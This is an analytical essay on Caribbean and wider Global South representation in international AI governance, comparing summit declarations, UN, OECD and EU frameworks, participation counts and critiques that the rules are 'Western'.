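# Who shapes international AI safety rules: the Caribbean and other under-represented regions

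## Who writes the rules for AI, and where the Caribbean stands

AI governance frameworks are the laws, treaties, principles, technical standards and company policies that set out how people should build, test and use artificial intelligence. Wealthy states, large technology companies and the bodies they control wrote most of the international frameworks. AI systems reach nearly every country, so governments and schools across Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Pacific and the Caribbean work with tools whose rules they had little part in writing.

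Trinidad and Tobago, a republic of about 1.5 million people off the coast of Venezuela, has a Ministry of Public Administration and Artificial Intelligence. On 22 January 2026 the minister, Dominic Smith, announced that the country would pilot an education programme run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. According to Newsday's *Trinidad and Tobago partners with OpenAI for education programme* (2026), he said the country did not want to be "left on the sidelines of the new digital era". OpenAI's announcement (2026) named eight partners in the first group, including Estonia, Jordan and Kazakhstan. Universities in the programme get ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for education. Secondary schools start with small pilots, which the company develops with local leaders to fit the curriculum.

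OpenAI mostly decides what such a chatbot will and won't tell a fifteen-year-old. It adjusts how its models behave with young users and prepares teaching material on AI with partners such as Common Sense Media, an American non-profit. A ministry can tailor the product to its lessons or turn it down, but nothing in the announcement gives partner governments a say over the model's underlying rules. How well those rules suit Trinidadian classrooms is still unknown. In a May update, OpenAI (2026) gave early results for five of the eight partners, but not for Trinidad and Tobago.

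The ministry is also assessing the country's readiness for AI, using a method from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. That method is also foreign, but Trinidad and Tobago is a member of UNESCO and has a vote there, which it does not have at OpenAI. The country will take up a non-permanent seat on the UN Security Council in January 2027 and intends to raise AI's effects on peace and security, as Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Now that it’s ‘SI’, will the ministry’s name change?* (2026) reported. In the speech that set out this plan, the prime minister also adopted President Trump's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence".

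Andrew Wheatley, Jamaica's minister responsible for science and technology, found that public bodies had already begun using AI, some of them before the necessary safeguards existed (Office of the Prime Minister, *Minister Wheatley Issues Urgent Directive to National AI Task Force*). He gave the national task force two weeks to recommend training and interim rules. Jamaica has a data protection law, but until it has rules for AI, the main AI-specific rules for civil servants are the terms set by the company that supplies the tool.

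### The main frameworks and their legal force

| Framework | Date | Who takes part | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019; revised 2023 and 2024 | 38 OECD members, plus non-members that adhere | Voluntary |
| G20 AI Principles | June 2019 | 19 countries and the EU; the African Union joined the G20 in 2023 | Voluntary |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2021 | 193 member states at adoption | Voluntary |
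| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | May 2023; company reporting since February 2025 | Seven wealthy democracies and the EU | Voluntary |
| AI summits | Bletchley Park 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026; Switzerland to follow in 2027 | Governments and companies that the host invites | Political declarations, not binding |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024 | European states, the EU and some states outside Europe | Binding on those that ratify |
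| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; duties phase in over several years | 27 EU member states | Binding |
| UN processes | Global Digital Compact 2024; Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue 2026 | All 193 UN members | Not binding |
| Technical standards, chiefly from ISO and IEC | Joint AI committee since 2017 | National standards bodies | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires them |
| AI companies' own policies | Companies revise them at will | The company alone | Contract terms for users |

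A binding rule creates a legal duty. The EU AI Act applies directly in every member state and also binds foreign companies that put AI systems on the European market. The Council of Europe's AI convention binds a state only after that state ratifies it. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists the convention's signatories in the first month: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. No Caribbean state was among them.

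Voluntary frameworks depend on governments being expected to follow them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, treats its recommendations as political commitments, so a government that adheres should do its best to carry them out but breaks no law if it fails. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) shows how quickly a small group can produce a text that gains support beyond the OECD. An expert group of just over fifty people held four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers adopted the result in May, and in June the leaders of the G20, the club of major economies, welcomed principles drawn from it. Four Latin American countries (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico) belong to the OECD, but no member of CARICOM, the Caribbean's main regional bloc, does. Non-members may adhere, and ten had done so by June 2025, according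 to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025), but they adhere to a text that others have already settled.

AI companies set rules for their users by contract. Anyone who opens an account accepts the provider's terms, and the provider can rewrite them, train the model to refuse certain requests, or close the account, all without a vote in any parliament. A government can forbid what a company allows, or decline to buy its products, but its leverage depends heavily on the size of its market. UNCTAD points out that technology companies have an incentive to work with governments in large markets and less need to work with those in small ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), consists of only a handful of large corporations.

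In practice, the types overlap. A voluntary technical standard becomes compulsory once a law or a large customer requires it. Under the Hiroshima process, G7 governments wrote a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI, and companies now report voluntarily on how they manage their own risks.

The summits first focused on AI safety in the narrow sense of preventing serious harm from advanced AI. (The worry about the fifteen-year-old belongs to the broad sense, which covers any protection of people from AI's harms.) Tony Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, credits the Bletchley Park summit with creating a shared vocabulary for frontier risks. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU committed to a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. The Paris summit turned to investment and adoption, the New Delhi summit tried to put countries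 outside the wealthy group at the centre, and the Swiss summit seems likely to return to safety. Oweke concludes that the summits have mobilised attention and money but produced little lasting coordination. He has negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, so he is not a neutral judge of the UN as an alternative, but the summits' record of non-binding declarations supports his conclusion.

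The frameworks with nearly universal membership have no legal force. The two binding frameworks came from European institutions, and companies write the rules that apply to users every day. In 2024, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI counted 118 countries that were party to none of seven major AI initiatives outside the UN, a figure UNCTAD repeats.

Some regions have written their own AI texts. The African Union has a Continental AI Strategy, and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has a voluntary guide. Twenty Latin American and Caribbean states signed the Santiago Declaration of October 2023, six of them Caribbean: Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Jamaica, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Suriname. CARICOM has no AI instrument of any kind, and its entry in the Caribbean AI Task Force's *Final Report* (2026) is "None". The report overstates the case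 when it describes CARICOM as the only comparable bloc without a *binding* collective instrument, since it classifies the African Union and ASEAN texts as non-binding too.

### Global South, Global Majority and small islands

Diplomats and scholars usually call the countries outside the wealthy group the Global South or, more recently, the Global Majority. Both names roughly cover Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, except for the wealthy industrial states in those regions.

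Both "Global South" and "Global Majority" are imperfect terms. "Global South" is geographically inaccurate, because Australia lies in the south and most of Asia in the north. It also puts China, which builds frontier models and regulates them, in the same category as Dominica, an island of some 70,000 people. Its boundaries are unclear too, since Chile and Mexico belong to the OECD, and the World Bank classes Barbados, Guyana and Trinidad and Tobago as high-income economies. "Global Majority" owes much to the British educator Rosemary Campbell-Stephens, who used it from the early 2000s to avoid describing most of humanity as a minority. Its supporters like that it does not define people by what they lack. But population size does not measure power, and a majority that includes India and China can have considerable influence without any representation from Saint Lucia.

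Small island developing states (SIDS) is a narrower, official label. The UN has recognised the group since 1992 because its members share problems caused by small markets, remoteness, and exposure to storms and rising seas. It includes most Caribbean countries, as well as Belize, Guyana and Suriname, which are not islands but have low-lying coasts.

### The Caribbean's states, languages and laws

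A treaty created the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) in July 1973. Its fifteen full members are Antigua and Barbuda, The Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Dominica, Grenada, Guyana, Haiti, Jamaica, Montserrat, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago. All are independent members of the UN except Montserrat, a British territory with a few thousand inhabitants. The bloc has about sixteen million people, according to TTT's *Martinique Joins CARICOM*. Well over half live in Haiti, while Jamaica has nearly three million people and Saint Kitts and Nevis about 50,000. Cuba and the Dominican Republic, two of the region's three most populous countries, are not full members, so CARICOM's full membership leaves out much of the Caribbean's population.

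English is the official language in thirteen of the fifteen members. Suriname uses Dutch, and Haiti uses French and Haitian Creole. People often speak a different language at home. The region has many Creoles, which are full languages that grew out of contact between several others, including Jamaican Patois, the French-based Kwéyòl of Saint Lucia and Dominica, and Sranan Tongo in Suriname. Jamaican Patois has no official status in Jamaica, although most people there speak it. Papiamento, which draws on Portuguese and Spanish, has official status in Aruba and Curaçao.

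These languages are a legacy of slavery. European traders shipped more than four million captive Africans to the Caribbean, and people from many language groups had to communicate on the plantations. Haiti's enslaved population freed itself and founded a state in 1804. Britain ended slavery in its colonies in the 1830s, France in 1848 and the Netherlands in 1863. Planters then brought in roughly half a million workers from India, and smaller numbers from China and Java, under indenture, a system of fixed-term contracts with harsh penalties for leaving. Their descendants make up a large share of the population in Guyana, Suriname and Trinidad. Anyone who asks for "the Caribbean view" of an AI rule is asking Hindu, Muslim, Christian and Vodou communities, in countries whose courts and schools follow British, French, Dutch or Spanish models.

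The region's interest in AI also predates ChatGPT by decades. *The Caribbean and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC), describes a conference at the University of the West Indies in Trinidad in December 1989. Engineers there proposed AI systems for assessing hurricane and earthquake risk to buildings. The organisers meant to continue, but research money was hard to find.

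A Caribbean government's power to sign or refuse an AI treaty depends on its constitutional status. ECLAC's Caribbean committee has sixteen independent states as members and thirteen territories as associates. The independent states can join treaties, pass their own AI laws and vote at the UN. In the British territories, such as Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, elected governments run most domestic affairs, while the UK government handles foreign relations and decides whether its treaties extend to them. Aruba, Curaçao and Sint Maarten are self-governing countries within the Kingdom of the Netherlands, which conducts their foreign policy. Most EU law does not apply there. Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands are subject to US federal law.

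Guadeloupe, Martinique and French Guiana are part of France and "outermost regions" of the EU, so EU law, including the AI Act, applies there. Martinique became an associate member of CARICOM on 16 June 2026, and French Guiana became the eighth in July, according to Virgin Islands News Online's *French Guiana becomes CARICOM’s eighth Associate Member*. The other six are Curaçao and the British territories of Anguilla, Bermuda, the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands, and the Turks and Caicos Islands. Associate members can join CARICOM's programmes and agencies but cannot vote on binding decisions, according to Caribbean360's *Martinique attends its first Caricom meeting as the 7th associate member*. A diplomatic source in Boursorama's *Caraïbes : la Guyane adhère à la Caricom et renforce son intégration régionale* (2026) said that French Guiana makes every commitment in France's name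 and that each must comply with French and EU law.

A future CARICOM rule on AI therefore could not displace the AI Act in Martinique. Saint Lucia, the next island to the south, has a full vote in CARICOM but no comparable statute. Yet Martinicans elect members of the French and European parliaments, which gives them, at least formally, more influence over the EU's AI law than the citizens of any independent Caribbean state have.

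## What counts as having a voice

People who call the Caribbean unrepresented in AI governance may mean several things. A state can sign a text, attend the meeting that adopts it, speak there, help draft it, hold a veto over it, or change its final content. Most figures on participation rely on signatures because they are the easiest to count, but signatures are weak evidence of the other kinds of participation.

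### From signing a text to changing it

New Zealand signed the Bletchley Declaration without having attended the summit that produced it. It was not among the 28 countries present at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and it joined in October 2024, almost a year after the wording was final. Many countries attended the Paris summit in February 2025 without signing its statement. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) records participants from over 100 countries, but The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gives the number of signatories as 58. The United States and the United Kingdom attended but refused to sign.

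Attending a summit doesn't guarantee a say in its main text. At Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement the next day, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Seventeen countries, including Chile, Indonesia and Kenya, signed only the ministers' statement.

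Commenting on a document is also different from drafting it. About thirty governments nominate experts to give technical feedback on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science of advanced AI. But its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and his team write the report.

Few states hold a veto over any AI text. When the United States and Britain refused to adopt the statement in Paris, the other governments adopted it anyway. The OECD is an exception because all its members must agree to its recommendations. Costa Rica, with about five million people, joined the OECD in 2021 and could have blocked the 2024 revision of the AI Principles, though a veto would not have let it write the text. Brazil, with more than 200 million people, had no veto because it adheres to the principles without being an OECD member.

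A state can sometimes change an outcome by refusing to sign. The Paris statement included a commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and a call to avoid market concentration. A year later, the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, which contains neither and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The American refusal in Paris probably contributed to these changes. But India, as host, also had reasons to want a text that almost anyone could sign, and we can't tell from the two documents how much each factor mattered.

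Companies can shape international AI rules without signing any agreement. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that firms such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set standards in practice because they control the infrastructure and lead the research. Trinidad and Tobago's arrangement with OpenAI fits this pattern.

Guyana's vice president, Bharrat Jagdeo, flew to New Delhi for the summit, and Guyana endorsed the declaration. *VP Jagdeo in India for AI Impact Summit* (2026), the press release on his arrival from Guyana's Department of Public Information, already mentions a draft. Guyana's attendance and endorsement are not evidence that it wrote or changed any of the text.

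### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The best-known figure on participation comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The Advisory Body, a group of experts whom the UN Secretary-General appointed, took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the UN's 193 member states were party to each:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
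- the G20 AI Principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a club of governments that has since merged with the OECD's AI work (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement (2024)

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven, while 118 countries were party to none. Another 44 countries were party to only one or two. Africa had the largest share of states in none, at 48 of 54, followed by Asia and the Pacific at 44 of 54, and Latin America and the Caribbean at 25 of 33. In that last region, only Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay were party to any. The 118 include all fourteen CARICOM states in the UN, as well as Cuba and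 the Dominican Republic.

The choice of initiatives explains part of this result. Only seven countries belong to the G7, so no more than seven can be party to every initiative in a sample that includes a G7 statement. Without that statement, the number rises to nine, because it must be the one missed by the two countries that were party to six initiatives. The Advisory Body also left out regional texts, such as the Santiago Declaration, and did not count a country as party to an initiative merely because the EU or the African Union was.

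It also excluded three texts with nearly universal support: UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, one on safe and trustworthy AI for development and one on helping countries build AI capacity. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. The table gives the Advisory Body's count and three recounts based on the same kind of membership lists.

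| Sample | States party to everything | States party to nothing | CARICOM states party to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Advisory Body's seven | 7 | 118 | 14 |
| The seven without the G7 statement | 9 | 118 | 14 |
| The seven plus the three UN texts | 6 or 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The seven plus the Paris and New Delhi declarations | 5 | About 87 | 11 |

Adding the three UN texts reduces the number of countries that are party to nothing from 118 to zero. The number party to all ten texts becomes uncertain, because the United States was outside UNESCO in 2021 and rejoined in 2023. The gap between countries hardly changes, since each of the 118 is now party to three texts, while Canada and Japan are each party to ten. The claim that most countries are party to nothing therefore depends entirely on which texts are sampled, but a few wealthy states are party to far more than everyone else whether or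 not the UN texts are included.

The recount also treats very different kinds of participation as equal. The G7 governments negotiated their statement among themselves. A state counts as supporting a General Assembly resolution adopted without a vote if it raised no objection. The United States led the drafting of one of the two resolutions, and China led the drafting of the other.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI disclosed the exclusions in a footnote, and they suited its purpose of examining initiatives with limited membership. But it was a UN body recommending new UN institutions, so it had an interest in finding that other forums left countries out. It did accept that small groups are understandable while governments are still experimenting, and it noted that several of the initiatives are open to later supporters.

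The count has changed since 2024, mainly because of the New Delhi summit, the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration had 91 endorsers after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined late, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Of these, 89 are countries and two are organisations, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. About thirty of the countries, including Guyana, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago, had been party to none of the Advisory Body's seven initiatives. Cuba also signed. Jamaica, Barbados and Haiti did not, and Fiji was the only small island state in the Pacific to sign.

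### Who belongs to the safety bodies

Several of these forums deal with AI safety in the narrow sense, and CARICOM states are almost entirely missing from them. The last column of the table shows how many CARICOM names each list would contain if the bloc's share matched its share of UN members (14 of 193).

| Forum | Countries | CARICOM names | CARICOM names in proportion to UN membership |
|---|---|---|---|
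| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 (original list) | 28 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | 10 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | 0 | 4.2 |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 89 | 3 | 6.5 |
| International network of AI safety institutes, July 2026 | 9, plus the EU | 0 | 0.7 |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026: countries that nominated experts | 29 | 0 | 2.1 |

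The absence of CARICOM states from a short list proves little. If someone drew 28 countries at random from the UN's members, all fourteen CARICOM states would be left out about one time in ten. For a list as long as the Paris one, that would happen less than once in a hundred. Paris is therefore better evidence of a real pattern than Bletchley, although we can't tell from the figures whether the organisers overlooked Caribbean governments or those governments chose not to sign.

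The zeros are also connected. The advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report draws on countries that Britain invited to Bletchley, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel*. Of the 29 countries with nominees for the 2026 edition, all but Mexico and New Zealand were at Bletchley. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is the only Bletchley country without a nominee. The 2023 guest list therefore still largely determines which governments comment on the main scientific review of AI safety.

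This supports an argument in the Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) that power in AI governance lies in convening the conversation, not in monopolising the technology. The British government's invitations shaped who took part for years, and India's produced a much longer list. But the host's power has limits, since France hosted in Paris and could not get the United States to sign.

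A place on a panel can also stay empty. For a time, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* listed the Philippines as "Awaiting nomination". A count of the panel's countries would have included the Philippines, even though it had no representative to comment on a draft.

The network of safety institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and Britain is now its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network grew out of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Germany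 and Italy signed that statement but are not listed as members in their own right, while Kenya joined the network without having signed.

Members of this network do write guidance. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the network's first joint document, which covers how outside evaluators should choose tests for AI models, compare results and bring out a model's full abilities. Singapore's institute also wrote a paper on testing whole AI systems instead of the models inside them. The UN lists Singapore among the small island developing states, so being a small island does not by itself keep a country from drafting guidance, but Singapore is also one of the richest countries in the world and has a public institute that tests AI.

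### An expert without a mandate, and territories with a distant one

One CARICOM national, Craig Ramlal, served on the UN Advisory Body. Ramlal, an engineer at the University of the West Indies in Trinidad, was among its 39 members, who came from 33 countries according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He took part in drafting, which no CARICOM government had done in any of the seven initiatives the Advisory Body counted. The resulting text recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue on AI, and the UN has since created both.

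But Ramlal did not represent Trinidad and Tobago. Members served in a personal capacity, the Secretary-General chose them, and no Caribbean government could instruct Ramlal or replace him. The final report reflected a majority consensus, so he may not have agreed with every line. The same limits apply to the expert from Saint Kitts and Nevis on the UN's new scientific panel, whose appointment appears in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

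An expert can bring knowledge of a region without having authority to make commitments on its behalf. It is hard to trace how much of that knowledge reaches the final text. The Advisory Body's consultations also leaned heavily towards Europe. It listed 47 meetings and other engagements for 2024, with 17 in Europe, two in Africa and none specifically in the Caribbean. The closest was a session with the UN's Latin American and Caribbean group on 21 May.

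Martinique, by contrast, formally took part in all seven initiatives because it is part of France, which signed every summit declaration, belongs to the safety network and nominated an expert to the International AI Safety Report. Neighbouring Saint Lucia formally took part in none. The French government has legal authority to speak for Martinicans, who help to elect it. But they choose only four of the 577 members of the National Assembly, so a French negotiator has little electoral reason to put Caribbean concerns ahead of those of mainland France.

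Puerto Rico has still less influence over the government that speaks for it. About 3.2 million people live there, more than in Jamaica. The United States represents them at every summit, but they cannot vote for the president, and their delegate in the House of Representatives cannot vote on the final passage of bills.

Legally, France and the United States represent these territories, so some Caribbean people are represented in all seven forums in the table through France and in five through the United States. But if having a voice means that someone can press the region's own concerns and answer to its people for doing so, Martinique has only a weak voice and Puerto Rico almost none, and a count of independent states leaves out both.

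### One state, one vote, or one person, one vote

The claim that the Caribbean is under-represented also depends on whether states or people should count equally. CARICOM's fourteen UN members hold 7.3 percent of the votes in the General Assembly. The bloc has about sixteen million people, or closer to nineteen million by some estimates, which is roughly 0.2 percent of a world population of more than eight billion. Its share of the votes is therefore thirty to forty times its share of the population. India has nearly 18 percent of the world's people and 0.5 percent of the votes.

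If the UN divided its 193 votes by population, India would have about 34 and all of CARICOM would have less than half of one. By that standard, the region's absence from Bletchley is not an anomaly, because its share of the 28 seats would have been about one-twentieth of a seat. The complaint that the Caribbean was missing therefore has to rest on the principle that states are equals, or on some other reason why small populations deserve a hearing.

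Some institutions count both states and population. When EU governments adopt a law such as the AI Act, they normally need the support of at least 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Under a similar rule at the UN, CARICOM's fourteen votes would still help meet the threshold for states but would hardly affect the one for population.

Voting by state also produces large inequalities within CARICOM. Haiti has well over half of the bloc's people but only one of its fourteen UN votes. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000 people, also has one, so each of its citizens has roughly two hundred times the voting weight of a Haitian.

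## In what sense the frameworks are Western

Many critics object less to who votes on AI governance frameworks than to what the frameworks contain, and they often call the frameworks "Western". They may mean that Western institutions write the frameworks, that the frameworks favour Western values, that they rest on evidence from Western countries, or that Western concerns determine which harms count as "safety". Any one of these can be true while the others are false. "Western" usually covers western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but people disagree about whether it covers the Caribbean.

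### Ramlal's argument and the decolonial critics

The Trinidadian engineer who served on the UN Advisory Body has made a Caribbean version of the complaint. Ramlal (2025), in *Integrating Caribbean realities into global AI safety policies*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues in roughly five steps:

1. Slavery and indenture brought people to the Caribbean and cost them much of their original languages. The cultures that grew up there are distinctive, and current AI systems handle them badly, which can cause misclassification and weaken safety mechanisms.
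2. Creole languages have few large digital collections, and foreign companies, laboratories and governments often control the data that exists. The region supplies raw material and then depends on foreign products.
3. Wealthier countries, which have the computing power and the data, heavily influence what "safety" means at summits and in regulation. The resulting frameworks often overlook small states.
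4. Caribbean economies rely on tourism and outsourced office work, so automation could hurt them badly, and skilled people may leave.
5. A definition of AI safety should therefore cover job losses, emigration and cultural loss, and international agreements should guarantee under-represented regions a place.

Much of Ramlal's argument depends on the claim that existing frameworks overlook small states, but he gives little support for it. He names eight laws and guidelines, all from Europe, the United States, Australia or organisations based there, and does not point to a clause in any of them that would harm a small state. One of the eight, the US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023, was a bill that Congress never passed. He leaves out UNESCO's Recommendation and every text from Asia and Africa, so we can't tell from his list whether the world's rules are Western.

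Ramlal himself never uses that word, though. He writes of "wealthier nations".

Okolo and Raji do call the dominance Western. They locate computing power, data and expertise mainly in the West, with China as a notable exception, and argue that other countries have to adopt systems built for very different societies. They describe this dependence as a contemporary form of technological colonialism. But China is a very large exception, since by their own figures it holds 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents and the United States 14.2 percent.

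The colonial comparison comes from an older tradition of decolonial writers, who argue that the hierarchies of colonial rule, including ideas about whose knowledge counts, outlasted the empires. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano called this "coloniality". The tradition owes much to Caribbean thinkers, especially Aimé Césaire and Frantz Fanon, both from Martinique. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac applied the idea to algorithms. They discussed low-paid workers who label training data, and a political consultancy that tested campaign tools in Nigeria and Kenya, where data protection was weaker than in Britain. They also asked whom AI standards protect and who has the power to spread them. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, so this criticism also came from inside the industry.

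Okolo and Raji report that Rwanda followed a decolonial approach in its national AI strategy, and they expect other African countries to do the same.

### Western, wealthy or powerful

The claim about institutions is partly true. Six of the seven countries that were party to every initiative in the United Nations Advisory Body's count are Western, and European organisations produced both binding frameworks. But the seventh country, Japan, held the G7 presidency when the group launched the Hiroshima process. South Korea hosted a summit, and Singapore helps write guidance on testing AI.

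A few cases help to separate being Western from being rich or powerful.

| State | Western | Rich per person | Large economy or AI industry | Role in the frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Party to all seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's count |
| Japan | No | Yes | Yes | Party to all seven |
| China | No | Less so | Yes | Party to two of the seven; led the drafting of a UN resolution |
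| Singapore | No | Yes | Small economy, strong AI sector | Helps to write testing guidance in the network of safety institutes |
| San Marino | Yes | Yes | No | Belongs to the Council of Europe; signed its AI convention in the first month |
| Barbados | Disputed | Yes | No | Party to none of the seven |
| Kenya | No | No | No | Party to two of the seven; belongs to the network of safety institutes |

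None of the three labels, "Western", "wealthy" and "powerful", fits every row. Japan and Singapore have a role without being Western, and Barbados has none despite being a high-income country. China is powerful enough to build frontier models, yet it was party to no more of the seven initiatives than Kenya was.

San Marino is the critics' best evidence that being European makes a real difference among very small states. It has about 34,000 people, fewer than Saint Kitts and Nevis, and almost no AI industry, but it could take part in drafting a binding AI treaty because it belongs to a European organisation. Five Latin American countries (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay) also joined those negotiations, according to Okolo and Raji. No Caribbean island did.

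It mattered less at Bletchley Park, where the host drew up the list. Norway, Denmark, Sweden and Portugal were not among the 28 countries there, while Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were. (The EU attended, so three of those four had indirect representation.)

Differences in power explain who builds AI much better than the divide between Western and non-Western countries does. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by forty experts, lists 59 notable AI models produced by institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 in China and 13 everywhere else. The United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 percent, and the rest of the world, including France, Germany, Canada and Australia, had 10 percent. Companies produced 91 percent of the notable models, so private firms in two countries,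 one of them not Western, make a great many decisions about safeguards.

"Wealthy countries and their allies" therefore describes the clubs better than "Western" does, and "two powerful countries and their companies" describes the industry. Adopting Chinese models or Singaporean guidance would help the Caribbean if the problem were Western culture, but if the problem is that a few rich or powerful actors decide for everyone, the region would just be depending on somebody else.

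The Caribbean AI Task Force mostly takes the second view. It warns against "copy-paste governance", meaning the adoption of rules that assume a large economy, a healthy budget and plenty of specialised regulators. A small European state would have much the same difficulty with them.

### Whose values

The frameworks state mostly the same values. Okolo and Raji find that the seven principles in the ASEAN guide resemble the OECD's, and that the Santiago Declaration adopts all ten of UNESCO's. China's 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework calls for AI that is safe, reliable, equitable and transparent. All of UNESCO's members adopted its Recommendation, the values text with the widest support, when the United States, the most powerful Western state, was not a member.

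Agreement may be a sign of Western influence, since governments copy the language of those who wrote first and almost nobody votes against fairness. But countries outside the West have also shaped these ideas, and calling human rights a Western import leaves out their work. Jamaica, for example, became independent in August 1962, and within months its diplomats were proposing an international year for human rights at the UN. In December 1963 the General Assembly accepted the idea and chose 1968.

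Frameworks differ in who can hold a right. European data protection law gives rights to identifiable individuals but gives a community no comparable right over its language or songs. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built language technology from thirty years of recordings. The Caribbean AI Task Force concludes from this work that communities must keep authority over such data. Ramlal's worry that companies will repackage Caribbean cultural expression also concerns a group, so it would still apply if every singer in an archive consented individually.

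The African Union's strategy differs more from the European model. As Okolo and Raji describe it, the strategy draws on ubuntu, a southern African idea that people become fully human through their relations with others. It also treats the erosion of African knowledge and cultural identity as a category of AI risk, whereas the EU AI Act sorts systems mainly by the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. The rest of the world does not reject the listed principles, so the claim about values holds only in the weaker sense that European law protects individuals much better than it protects groups.

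The Caribbean is hard to place in a contrast between the West and the rest. English is the official language in most of CARICOM, and several members still send their final appeals to the Privy Council in London. A lawyer in Kingston can read the EU AI Act in her country's official language and will find many of its legal ideas familiar. Decolonial writers would answer that conquest put those languages and courts there, so their presence can't count as consent. They are right about the history, but Caribbean legislatures have kept, amended and debated these institutions in the decades since independence. Treating the institutions as foreign would dismiss those choices.

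For many people, the gap is within their own country. A Jamaican may deal with the courts in English and speak Patois with her family. A framework can suit the courts but fail in her home, and a government that negotiates only in English may not notice the failure.

### Where the evidence comes from

The Caribbean AI Task Force states that global evidence on AI's social and economic effects is "highly skewed" towards high-income, English-language settings, citing the UN's scientific panel. The panel did write that this evidence is "concentrated in high-income, English-language contexts", although the word "highly" is the Task Force's own. The panel added that economic studies lean towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work, and that the facilities for evaluating AI are concentrated by language and geography.

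The panel gives no count of studies and no citation for the finding, so it is the judgement of forty specialists and not a measurement. The panel's treatment of jobs offers some support. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 percent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. The results differ even though both countries are rich and have large formal sectors, and neither result would help a Jamaican minister much in predicting how AI will affect jobs in Montego Bay.

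The South Centre (2026), a think tank that developing countries set up in Geneva, argues that aggregate global figures leave out detail that a government needs, because the effects of AI depend on how fast a country adopts it and on the country's main industries.

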